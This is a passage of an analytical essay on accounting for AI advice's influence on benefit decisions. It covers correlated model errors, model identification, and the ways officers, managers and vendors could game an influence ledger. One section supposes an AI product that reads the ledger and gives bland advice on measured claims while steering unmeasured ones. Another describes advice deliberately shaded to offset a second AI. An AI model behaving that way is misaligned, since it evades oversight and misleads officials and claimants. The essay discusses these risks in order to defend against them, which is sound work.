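Separate budgets are sound only if each company queries its own data stream, unaffected by other companies' results, and no shared limit ever blocks its queries because of what others have done. Tholoniat and colleagues think these conditions almost certainly can't be met in practice, and they advise against loosening the shared limit to get closer to them.

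One joint budget avoids both failures. Anything the last company learned through the altered data or the exhausted cap had already left the browser in another company's result, and had already been deducted from the joint budget. In the paper's example, a shoe shop and an advertising firm each request a report that uses 0.1. Each has 0.4 left of its own 0.5, and the joint budget falls from 4 to 3.8. The privacy guarantee depends on the joint budget. The design keeps the separate budgets only to stop one company from using up the joint budget before others can draw on it.

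### What carries over to advice

Neither theorem applies directly to the benefit office, because both concern ε, and no vendor guarantees an ε for its advice. The linear growth doesn't carry over either, because advice can't change more than 100% of decisions, whereas privacy loss has no upper limit. Separate influence accounts can also err in either direction, as the totals of 2 and 18 did, whereas separate privacy budgets understate the loss.

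The first theorem is a good analogy. The summary shapes what the officer asks the chatbot, and the chatbot can also affect the summary through the files. For example, an officer drafts a note with a chatbot in May, the note goes into the claimant's file, and the assistant summarises the file in June. A trial of the summary would count a phrase that came from the chatbot as the summary's influence.

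A looser version of the second theorem applies here. Suppose the office switches off all its AI products when their combined influence reaches a monthly limit. In a month of difficult claims, the score changes many decisions early, and the office reaches the limit on the 18th. Because the summary is switched off too, its account for that month shows fewer reversals than usual, even though the summary itself hasn't changed. Comparing reversals per advised decision helps, but the claims from before the 18th may still differ from the later ones.

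Some arithmetic does carry over exactly, without an ε. If the office switches its products on one at a time, any decision that differs between "all on" and "all off" must have changed at some step, so the joint gross change rate is at most the sum of the gross rates for the steps. The net rates for the steps add up exactly to the joint net rate, as in the table. Separate accounts also add up when the products work on separate claims, provided that no output or habit passes from one set to the other.

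If the office needs only the total influence, it can run a single trial that withholds all the products it controls at once. Splitting the 3,140 claims into four groups instead of two would let it study how two products interact, but would widen the margin of error on their joint effect from about 3.3 percentage points to 4.7. The margin on the interaction would be 6.6 points, nearly as large as the eight-point interaction in the table. The trial can't cover private chatbots or the consultants' checklist, so the office must estimate their influence separately and report it as a range.

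### When several inputs change together

Even a correct joint total can hide the fact that much of it depends on one model. Differential privacy has a rule for inputs that change together, called group privacy. The basic guarantee covers a change in one record. If two datasets differ in k records, one can get from the first to the second by changing a record at a time. Each step changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so

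P[A(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · P[A(D_k) ∈ S].

The privacy loss for a group of k people is at most kε. At ε = 0.1, a household of four can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 1.49, compared with 1.11 for one person. The square-root bound from advanced composition doesn't apply here because it requires fresh noise in each of many analyses, and this is a single analysis.

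If the assistant, the scoring feature and the officers' chatbot all run on one company's model, an update to that model can change three pieces of advice on the same claim. If changing any one of them could multiply the probability of refusal by at most e^0.2 (about 1.22), whatever the other two were, changing all three could multiply it by at most e^0.6 (about 1.82).

The derivation is sound for any inputs, but the office can't establish its premise. An officer who ignores one warning may act on three that agree, so an estimate of one product's influence may be too low if it was made while the other products were giving different advice. The office can still borrow the choice of unit. Cookie Monster protects everything a device did in a period as a unit because those events belong together. The ledger should group its charges by underlying model as well as by product, since products built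 on the same model will change together.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Buying from several vendors helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

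The effective number of independent judges summarises this kind of overlap. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0 each model counts fully, and at ρ = 1 all the models count as one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three providers, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other.

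| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Six frontier and five smaller open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

At Kohli's correlation, adding more models could never raise the effective number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In that test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, well short of the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give. A user cannot spot the other 9%, because a panel that is unanimously wrong gives the same verdicts as one that is unanimously right, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple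 AI advisers* (2026) points out.

The most independent pairs in the tests by Hossain and colleagues combined a frontier model with a smaller open one, with a correlation of 0.07. But independence alone doesn't make a weaker product worth buying. Adding five smaller models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

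Reading the products' outputs side by side is a poor test of independence. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models and found that pairs whose answers were very similar in meaning shared errors about as often as pairs whose answers were dissimilar. They got better results by compressing two models' texts together, as in a zip file, and measuring how much space the shared patterns saved, after correcting for which characters each model used. Excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as high among the most different pairs by this measure as among the most similar. The overall association was modest, though, so the measure is better for choosing which pairs to examine than for declaring two products independent.

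None of these studies used benefit claims, and the correlation may be higher or lower for them. The office can measure its own. Suppose it runs 200 old claims with known outcomes through two products that each recommend a decision. Each is wrong on 20 claims, and they are both wrong on 12. Independent products would share about two errors. The correlation is

(0.06 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56,

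so the two products count as about 1.3. The estimate is rough because it depends on so few errors.

Products may also share a source other than a model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that AI stages with the same context and model family may be "several views of one failure path". The assistant and the scoring feature read the same claimant's file, so if someone has misfiled the bank statement, both may report it missing even if they run on unrelated models.

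### Finding out which model a product uses

The office should ask each vendor which model its product uses and require notice of any change. If the office can type its own questions into the product, it can also check the vendor's answer. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models by their one-word replies to requests such as "Name a poet". Most models give the popular answer, but each habitually answers some requests differently. For example, when asked to name a smell, one model may keep saying "petrichor" where most say "lavender". From 40 answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. In a similar test, accuracy fell by up to 16 percentage points when the model had hidden instructions of the kind vendors use to give a chatbot a name and manner.

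Parikh then checked 96 services that offered open models through a marketplace, for $7.20 in total. Ninety-two matched the model they advertised. One advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4, one was consistent with the right model on a different setting, and two remained unexplained. Resellers of model access did worse. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, asked for obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows, including some it reliably gets wrong, and compared the replies with those of the official service. Seven of 28 services were inconsistent with the model they advertised. A check cost about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra, so the office could afford one every month.

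Both methods need a product that accepts open questions. The officers' chatbot does, but the one-page summary and the amber score don't, so for those the office has to rely on what the vendor tells it. Counts of tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for text, are a weak substitute. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested these counts on new cases and reached a verdict on only half of them. Among the cases with a verdict, it recognised half of the pairs that came from the same model family.

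Comparing answers can also suggest a link between models that no vendor has announced. Writer's Palmyra X5 had no publicly named base model, but Parikh found that it and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Kim and colleagues found that an earlier Palmyra model and a Google model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither result proves that one model derives from the other, but two products that give the same wrong answers that often should count as one source in the ledger, whatever their history.

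### How people weigh several AI advisers

A common source's influence depends on how officers combine the advice they receive. In Liu and Sinchaisri's city-manager experiment, people who saw advice from an employer's AI and a personal AI together gave the two a combined weight of 0.65 and their own first forecast about a third.

The employer's AI had the same weight, 0.65, when it was the only source, and the personal AI had 0.55 by itself. Two vendors that each tested their product alone would report shares that add up to 1.20, more than the whole decision. Adding the second AI seems mostly to have reduced the first one's weight and left the person's share about the same. However, the 0.65 for the employer's AI alone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.79, and the rounds with two sources used different tasks and came later for everyone. The advice was also fixed in advance, so participants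 couldn't ask one source a follow-up question prompted by the other.

*More Isn't Always Better* also found that influence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of advisers. Its 348 participants made yes-or-no predictions about people's income, reoffending or interest in a second date. In the part on panel size, each person got advice from one, three or five AI advisers. These were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by a language model. In the income task, people who had first disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer 54% of the time with one adviser, 64% with three and 60% with five, though these differences could have been due to chance.

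Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect. When all three advisers agreed, people who had first disagreed switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when the panel was split. The other two tasks showed a similar gap, with 56% versus 28% and 63% versus 35%. A unanimous panel swayed people even when it was wrong. In the income task, participants who were right at first kept their answer only 21% of the time when a unanimous panel was wrong, compared with 60% when the panel was split.

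A common source is a bigger problem than the weights alone show, because products built on the same model will agree more often than independent products would, and people rely on products more when they agree. An officer who sees the same point in the summary and the chatbot's answer may take it as confirmation, even though the second product has added almost no evidence.

### One source with most of the weight

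Suppose the benefit officer gives 0.35 of the weight to the official assistant, 0.30 to a personal chatbot and 0.35 to their own judgement. The officer first puts the cleaner's weekly earnings at £100, and both products suggest £140. The result is

0.35 × £140 + 0.30 × £140 + 0.35 × £100 = £126.

With full access to the calculation, the assistant's vendor would find that its product had moved the figure by £14, and the chatbot's vendor would find that its product had moved it by £12. Each vendor could fairly say that its product has about a third of the weight, roughly the same as the officer. But if both products run on the same model, that model has 0.65 of the weight. Whenever a fault in the model adds £40 to both products' estimates for a claim, it adds £26 to the figure the officer uses.

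When products are only partly alike, their combined error falls between the independent and identical cases. Suppose each product's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of £40. Together, the products contribute a typical error of about £18 to the officer's figure if their errors are independent, £23 if the errors have a correlation of 0.56, and £26 if the errors are identical.

The ledger can show this by totaling influence by source as well as by product. It would list the two products at 0.35 and 0.30, and the model they share at 0.65. If the office doesn't know whether two products share a model, it should show both the separate weights and the combined one until it finds out.

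### When advisers offset each other

Independent advisers that disagree produce the opposite error. Suppose the assistant suggests £140 and the chatbot £60. The officer's figure is then

0.35 × £140 + 0.30 × £60 + 0.35 × £100 = £102.

The assistant has raised the figure by £14 and the chatbot has lowered it by £12, so together they have moved the decision by £2. The ledger should record that £2, rather than the £26 that comes from adding the two amounts without regard to direction.

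Liu and Sinchaisri set up offsetting advice of this kind in the last part of their experiment. In some rounds, the employer's AI was wrong by exactly as much as the personal AI, in the opposite direction. If w₀, w_E and w_P are the weights on the person's first forecast, the employer's AI and the personal AI, then

final error = w₀ × (error of first forecast) + (w_P − w_E) × (error of personal AI).

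When the two AI sources have equal weights, their errors cancel and only part of the person's own error remains. With the officer's weights of 0.35 and 0.30, a twentieth of the chatbot's error also remains. Participants' average error was 24.9 with the offsetting advice and 30.3 without it, on forecasts that could range from 0 to 1,000. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

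A small charge like this can change easily. If the chatbot is down for a day, the officer may give the assistant more weight. At 0.65, the weight the employer's AI had by itself in the experiment, the figure would rise from £102 to £126. The office should therefore keep the separate pulls of £14 and £12 next to the £2 charge, so it can see which small charges depend on two products that disagree.

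Opposing effects cancel only within one decision. If the chatbot takes the £12 off a neighbour's earnings instead, both awards have changed, and the institution has to add the two amounts in its ledger, as a gross change rate would.

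## How the account can be gamed

Officers, managers and vendors all control something the ledger depends on, and each may prefer a lower total. Some of the ways they could lower it have real or simulated parallels in online advertising and in public registers of AI use. Others are only plausible, such as an AI product adapting its advice to the ledger.

### Officers

Suppose the case software hides the AI summary until the officer records a first judgement. The officer can still get AI advice early, by asking a colleague who has the file open or by pasting the evidence into a private chatbot. The first and final judgements then match, and the ledger shows no influence.

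This kind of cheating would make officers agree too often with advice they supposedly hadn't seen. In the earlier example, officers agreed with the AI on 62% of claims when the office withheld the AI's advice and on 81% when they had it. If recorded first judgements agree with the hidden advice 75% of the time, the excess is 13 of a possible 19 points, so officers had probably seen similar advice on about two-thirds of the claims. The office can run this check on a whole team without accusing anyone. The check works less well if officers also used chatbots when the office withheld the advice, because the 62% is then too high and the excess looks too small.

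An officer in a hurry can distort the record in the opposite direction by clicking "approve" on every claim to reveal the summary. If that officer ends up approving 55% of claims, the ledger will record the other 45% as reversed by the advice. A long run of identical first judgements, each entered within seconds, is easy to spot. Asking for a sentence of reasons would slow both shortcuts down, though officers could have a chatbot write it.

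Officers can avoid a rule that applies only above a certain amount by splitting decisions. If the office asks for a first judgement only on awards over £1,000, an officer who owes a claimant £1,800 in arrears can enter two payments of £900 and skip the step both times. Decisions would then cluster just below the threshold. If about 40 a month normally fall between £900 and £1,000, and another 40 between £1,000 and £1,100, a shift to 65 and 15 is very unlikely to be chance. The office can apply the threshold to the total of all changes to a claim over three months, much as Cookie Monster treats everything a device does in a week as one unit. An officer can still wait for the next quarter, and some claims do genuinely change twice.

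Officers can also paste AI text into their notes and present it as their own instead of labelling it. This matters little for the official assistant, because the audit trail already shows that the summary was open. The office can also search the notes for long runs of words from saved summaries, ignoring regulations quoted in both. Labels matter more for private chatbots because they may be the only record of use, but the office has no saved chatbot text to compare with the notes.

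The simplest way for officers to game the account is to stop using the tools that keep logs. If recorded AI use falls from 500 claims a month to 300 while officers work just as fast and write notes of the same length, some use has probably moved to private phones. After a sudden fall like this, the office should re-estimate what share of AI use its logs capture before it reports any success. It can also keep the official assistant at least as convenient as the alternatives. Neither step will reveal what an officer asked on a private phone.

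### Managers

A manager can lower the total without changing any entries by deciding that a product isn't AI or that a step isn't a decision. For example, the manager might classify the scoring feature as a set of business rules, or describe putting the cleaner's claim in the slow queue as scheduling.

A New York City law leaves a similar choice to the organisations it regulates. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias and publish it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these audits a few months later, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and the required notice to applicants from 13. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

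The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the law does not apply to employers as long as human managers play the predominant role.

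A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use such a tool, and one firm told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to, which is the problem the study's title refers to. Later evidence suggests many failures. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors found 17 potential violations at 32 companies where the city's enforcement agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state audit called enforcement "ineffective".

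I think the definition makes a mistake that the benefit office could easily repeat. It makes coverage depend on how much influence a tool has, which nobody knows until someone measures it. If the office recorded only products with "substantial" influence, managers would have to guess each product's influence before it was measured, and they would have an interest in guessing low, so exposure alone should be enough for an entry.

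California is a clearer case, because the reported number changed while the legal definition stayed the same. State agencies must report any "high-risk" automated system, meaning one that assists or replaces human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records responses from 198 of 204 agencies, none of which reported such a system. The state's chief technology officer told CalMatters (2025) that it was up to agencies to interpret the law and that the department knew only what they reported. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use. One of them, the COMPAS assessment of prisoners, had been in use for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

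The department credits the increase to a more thorough review, which included meetings with agencies. But its report describes checks only on agencies that said they had a high-risk system, not on those that answered "none". Six of the checked agencies then decided that their systems fell outside the definition and withdrew the entries, including one for an AI tool that the Department of Finance uses to analyse bills. The review was therefore better suited to removing doubtful entries than to finding missing ones. The benefit office should spend most of its checking time on the teams and products that report no AI.

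It can also take the choice of scope away from the managers whose figures depend on it. Someone outside their line of command would rule on each exclusion and publish the reason. If managers changed a definition, the office would recalculate the previous year's total under the new definition, so nobody mistook the change for a fall in influence. Comparing the ledger with the case software would reveal some cases where managers had defined a decision too narrowly. If the software sent 12,000 decision letters and the ledger contained 9,500 decisions, managers would have to explain the difference of 2,500.

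That comparison would miss the slow queue, which produces no letter. An outside reviewer also depends on what managers disclose. The state comptroller first criticised New York City's oversight of AI in 2023, and City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still relies on agencies to declare their own tools and has no complete inventory.

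Managers can also measure influence properly and then publish only the results they like. This seems to have happened with the New York audits, which compare the rates at which hiring tools select different groups. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet people who work for audit firms said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The benefit office could register every trial before it starts and commit to publishing the result. A manager could still make the trial too small to find anything, so the registration should state the smallest effect the trial could detect.

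### Vendors

A vendor can spread its advice over many small features. Suppose the scoring vendor replaces one amber score with five prompts on different screens, and each changes the approval rate by one point. Effects that small are impractical to detect, so five separate trials would probably find nothing. A single trial that withholds all five prompts could detect the combined five-point effect in just over three months. The office should therefore test all of a vendor's features together, and its contracts should require each vendor to provide a single switch that turns them all off. This grouping fails if some of the features arrive through another company's software under a different name.

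Vendors can also influence a decision without recommending anything. For example, the case software might show the officer two options, "refuse" and "refer to fraud team", and put "request evidence" in a second menu. There is then no recommendation to log, and the officer seems to have chosen freely. Both the New York and the California definitions refer to simplified outputs such as scores and classifications, so a list of options might fall outside them too.

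The evidence would be a change in what officers do after an update. If they requested evidence on 20% of claims in May and 12% in June, the office should check what changed on the screen. It could then show the old menu on a random half of claims and compare the request rates. This requires a saved copy of the options as they appeared before the update. If the product has never offered "phone the claimant", no earlier menu will include it, and the office would have to add the option itself.

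### Advice that allows for a second opinion

If a vendor knows that officers often check its product against a popular chatbot, it can adjust the product's advice in advance. Liu and Sinchaisri work out how far an adviser should go. In their model, the adviser wants the final decision to land on some target and can predict what the other AI will recommend, but doesn't know whether the person will consult it. The best advice moves away from the other AI's recommendation by

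shift = (1 + 1/a) · pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] × (target − other AI's advice).

Here p is the probability that the person consults the other AI. The adviser's precision, a, is how reliable the person thinks the adviser is, relative to their own first estimate. Relative trust, t, is the weight on the other AI relative to the combined weight on the adviser and the person's own estimate. With p = 0.5, t = 1 and a = 1, the shift is 2 × 0.5/2.5, or 0.4 of the gap.

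Suppose the assistant's target for the cleaner's weekly earnings is £120, the officer's first estimate is also £120, and the chatbot's estimate will be £140. The gap is −£20, so the assistant recommends £112. An officer who doesn't ask the chatbot averages £120 and £112 and settles on £116. One who does ask gives half the weight to the chatbot's figure and a quarter to each of the other two, and settles on £128. The average squared error across the two cases is 40, compared with 50 if the assistant had recommended £120.

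The target may be the true figure. If the cleaner really earns £120, the assistant has given a wrong figure to make the final decision more accurate on average. A vendor paid by results might instead aim for lower awards, and the same formula would apply. The model also includes a correction for the person's own first estimate, but it is zero here because that estimate is already on target.

Making the second opinion compulsory would give the adviser more control. If the officer always consults the other AI, the shift in the example grows to twice the gap, so the assistant recommends £80 and the officer settles on exactly £120. The adviser can offset only the part of the other AI's advice that it can predict, so a better policy is to vary the second source and not tell the vendor which one officers will use. The model also assumes that people take advice at face value, but an officer who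 knew about the adjustment could allow for it.

The office can look for this pattern in old claims with known earnings. If the assistant's target is the true figure and it shifts its advice by 0.4 of the gap, its advice will be £4 too low for every £10 the chatbot's figure is too high. Unrelated products should show no such pattern, and products built on the same model will usually err in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions could also have an innocent cause, such as the vendor training its product to correct common chatbot mistakes.

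A contract that penalises the assistant's own errors would help too. Liu and Sinchaisri show that when departing from a benchmark is penalised, the best advice moves back towards the benchmark, which here could be the true figure. If the target was already the true figure, the penalty makes the officer's final figure slightly less accurate. I would accept that loss, because a claimant who appeals, or an auditor who reads the file, will see the £112 without the chatbot's £140 beside it. This result is so far theoretical. The researchers wrote the offsetting advice in the City Manager experiment themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that any vendor's product behaves this way.

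### Flooding the ledger

A shared limit creates the opposite temptation, to use it up. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat and colleagues describe how this could happen to a browser's joint privacy budget. Any website can request reports, and registering a new web address is cheap, so a malicious site can record ads under many fake addresses and then automatically redirect the visitor through them. Each address requests a report and uses its own allowance. If the joint budget is 8 and each address may use 1, eight fake addresses can empty it in one visit. An honest shop the person visits later gets only blank reports. An attacker can also spread the requests over weeks to make them harder to notice.

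*Big Bird* limits the privacy budget that sites consume, not the number of requests they make, because requests are a poor guide to privacy loss. Most ads never lead to a purchase and use none of the budget, so a strict limit on requests would block honest sites, while a generous one would fail to stop an attacker. One quota covers the budget a site can use up through the ads it shows, and another covers what it can use up through the purchases it records. A separate rule lets each user action bring in only two or three new addresses, so an attacker needs many real clicks as well as many fake addresses.

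The quotas come from ordinary use. If N is the number of shops that draw on a person's data in one period, M the number of sites that show the relevant ads, and n the number of shops that draw on any one of those sites, then in the simplest case

joint budget = max(N, n × M) × allowance per shop.

In data from the advertising company Criteo on 1.4 million devices, high but typical values were N = 4, M = 2 and n = 4, which gives a joint budget of 8. Tholoniat and colleagues then simulated attacks on these data.

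| Simulation | Median error in honest sites' results |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5.2% |
| Attack on a joint budget without quotas | 48.5% |
| Attack on a joint budget with quotas | 5.5% |
| Same, but the attacker knows what is left in every quota | 28.6% |

The error depended heavily on the size of the quotas. When the quota for sites that show ads was a quarter of the one in the table, honest sites had an error of 14.0% even without an attack. When it was two and a half times as large, the attack raised the error to about 20%.

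The benefit office would be open to a similar attack if its ledger counted pieces of advice. Suppose the limit is 10,000 a month, and the scoring vendor adds a tip to each of the 12 screens an officer sees per claim. A thousand claims would produce 12,000 tips, so the office would reach the limit before the month ended and have to pause its other products, including the summary that spots overlooked disability premiums. A vendor selling a rival summary might welcome this, as might a team that wants the ledger abolished. It could also happen without bad intent, if someone added the tips because they thought officers would like them.

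*Big Bird*'s principle suggests counting each changed decision once, however many pieces of advice contributed to it. All the advice on a claim can reverse its outcome at most once, so a thousand tips on one claim add no more than one to the gross count. If the tips change one decision in 500, they add two to the count each month. The office couldn't measure such a small effect separately, but it can include the tips in a trial of everything from that vendor.

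Quotas for each vendor and team would keep any one of them from using up the shared limit on reversals. If the office allows 50 reversals a month and its ten teams usually have between three and seven each, a quota of eight per team would leave room for a bad month. A vendor with several brand names should have one quota covering all of them.

A quota can become a target, as Tholoniat and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that produces a lot of output could use up a team's quota and crowd out that team's useful summary, although other teams would keep theirs. Real but trivial changes can also flood the account. If a product rounds 2,000 awards by £1 each, it has changed 2,000 decisions, so the office needs to weight its charges by what is at stake.

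### A system that can read the ledger

An AI product with access to the office's files might also have access to the ledger. It could then give bland advice on claims that the office measures closely and try to influence the office mainly on claims that it measures poorly or that matter most. This concern is theoretical, but the same pattern could arise without the product planning it. If a vendor adjusts its product in response to complaints, and the complaints are mainly about measured claims, the product will become more cautious on those claims and may not change on the rest.

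The benefit office would be especially exposed because it has good reason to keep people who face eviction out of its trials. Suppose these people make 100 of its 1,000 monthly claims, and advice reverses 20 of those decisions and nine of the other 900. The trial, which excludes the 100, would show a gross change rate of 1%. The true rate is 2.9%, and over two-thirds of the reversals affect people who may lose their homes.

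The office can deny every advising product access to the ledger and to the list of claims in a trial. It should also wait until the product has saved its advice on a claim before choosing whether to withhold it, so the advice can't depend on the choice. For eviction claims, officers can record a first judgement before they see the summary, which hardly delays the claimant. The office could then see any large gap between the reversal rates for serious and routine claims, though some gap would be normal because serious claims are often harder. These steps don't stop a product from recognising an eviction case by its contents and treating it differently.

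### Who may see the remaining allowance

The last row of the table above supports keeping the balances secret. The attacker who could see what was left in each quota did far more damage than the one who chose at random. But the simulation also let the first attacker recognise every returning visitor, so knowing the balances may not explain the whole difference. A vendor or team that knew the ledger had room for only three more reversals this month could time a flood to shut everything down, and managers could postpone difficult claims until the next month.

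Tholoniat and colleagues hid the balances in Cookie Monster for a different reason, to protect the user's data. That reason is much weaker for the benefit office, because a total of 40 reversals reveals almost nothing about any one claimant unless the office publishes figures for very small groups. Even in the browser, the balances are hidden only from advertisers, and users can see them on the dashboard. Claimants and the public are in a similar position to those users, and vendors to the advertisers.

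Secrecy also protects institutions from embarrassment. In late 2020, California's employment department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after AI tools gave applicants fraud scores, and about 600,000 of the claims later proved legitimate. The department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the system, saying that details could help criminals. The state's 2026 inventory names the department's fraud-detection system and its supplier, so that much was evidently safe to publish. The department may still have good reason to hide the patterns the system looks for.

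The benefit office can similarly publish part of its account and withhold the rest. It should publish its definitions, its list of products, the limit, the method and the totals for each closed quarter. It can withhold the current balance and the list of claims under measurement, which someone would need to time an attack or avoid a check. An outside auditor should receive a dated copy of both every week, because managers can quietly alter a balance that only they can see. The public would still learn of a problem up to three months late, and on the day the summary disappears from their screens, officers will work out that the allowance has run out.

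## Why AI use is under-reported and how to get honest reports

When an officer uses a private phone to ask a chatbot about a claim, the office will usually learn of it only if the officer mentions it. Officers who keep quiet may be embarrassed, unsure whether they broke a rule, or worried about their jobs, and most probably aren't trying to lower the ledger's total. Managers and the institution itself can also gain from a low total, and sometimes from a high one. These motives call for different remedies, and none of the remedies helps with influence that officers haven't noticed.

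### Why officers keep quiet

The best evidence on stigma comes from students. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. If the answers were accurate, the two figures would be roughly equal, because every student is also somebody's peer. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, the researchers then asked undergraduates to explain the gap, and most attributed it to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. The gap may overstate how much students conceal, because they can be wrong about what their peers do.

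Concealment seems to be common at work too. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. The true share could be higher, because people who hide AI use from a manager may also hide it from a survey. But the 57% might also include employees who only once let a chatbot tidy an email.

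Officers may also fear that they have broken a rule, even if they don't know what the rule is. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes 98 interviews across eleven teams at a software company. Of the 65 people asked about AI policy, 41 knew of no policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and six said they knew the policy and followed it. Of the 36 people who reported using AI most often, 31 were unaware of a policy or unclear on its details. Someone unsure of the rules can't tell whether an honest answer would mean admitting to a violation, and may hide use that the rules allow.

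The company commissioned these interviews, one of its own staff conducted them all, and nobody checked the answers against logs. Some people may have said what they thought the company wanted to hear. The wording also varied. On a scale from 0 to 5, the top score meant "most working days" on ten teams' forms and several times a day on the eleventh, so the company can't properly combine the answers into one rate. The benefit office should settle the wording of its questions before the first survey and keep it the same every year.

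The third motive is fear of replacement. If 30 officers each report that AI saves them one day in five, a manager may conclude that 24 officers would be enough. This motive is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for shame. The office can reduce the fear by keeping individual reports away from anyone who decides on staffing, and by promising this in writing before it asks for reports.

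### What managers and the institution have to lose

A manager may have tolerated officers' use of private chatbots because it helped to clear the backlog. An honest count would then expose the manager along with the officers. Reports that go through line managers are therefore likely to understate AI use, even if every officer is candid.

One motive for the institution to under-report is liability, because a claimant who appeals could cite a ledger entry suggesting that AI advice reversed the decision. Freedom-of-information laws also discourage record-keeping, because people can request only the records that exist. In 2025 *New Scientist* used the UK's law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. An official who reads about such a case may decide to keep fewer records.

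An institution that relies heavily on automation can also take on legal duties. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An institution could try to avoid the rule by pointing to a human who makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

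SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court disagreed, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract (wording reproduced in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court noted a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges left a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, according to the National Law Review.

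The SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts, so it doesn't settle how the test would apply to housing benefit. But if officers refused 97 of every 100 claims with a red score, a claimant could argue that the score was the real decision, and the ledger would be the obvious evidence. An institution that fears this argument has a reason not to measure the score's influence. But measuring it might also help the institution's defence. If a trial found that officers refused 95 of 100 similar claims when they couldn't see the score, the score would have made little difference, although a court might still look only at how closely officers followed it.

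The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the amendments would replace the general ban on fully automated decisions with looser rules. In March 2026 the digital-rights network EDRi found, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), that governments appeared to have dropped this change from a compromise text. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the final talks can begin only after that. As of December 2026, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply as before. The amendment that delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems is a separate part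 of the same package.

### Pressure to report more

Many employers want their staff to use AI, and staff may exaggerate their use to please them. The host of Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* raised this possibility with Imas, who agreed that whether people overstate or understate their use depends on the setting.

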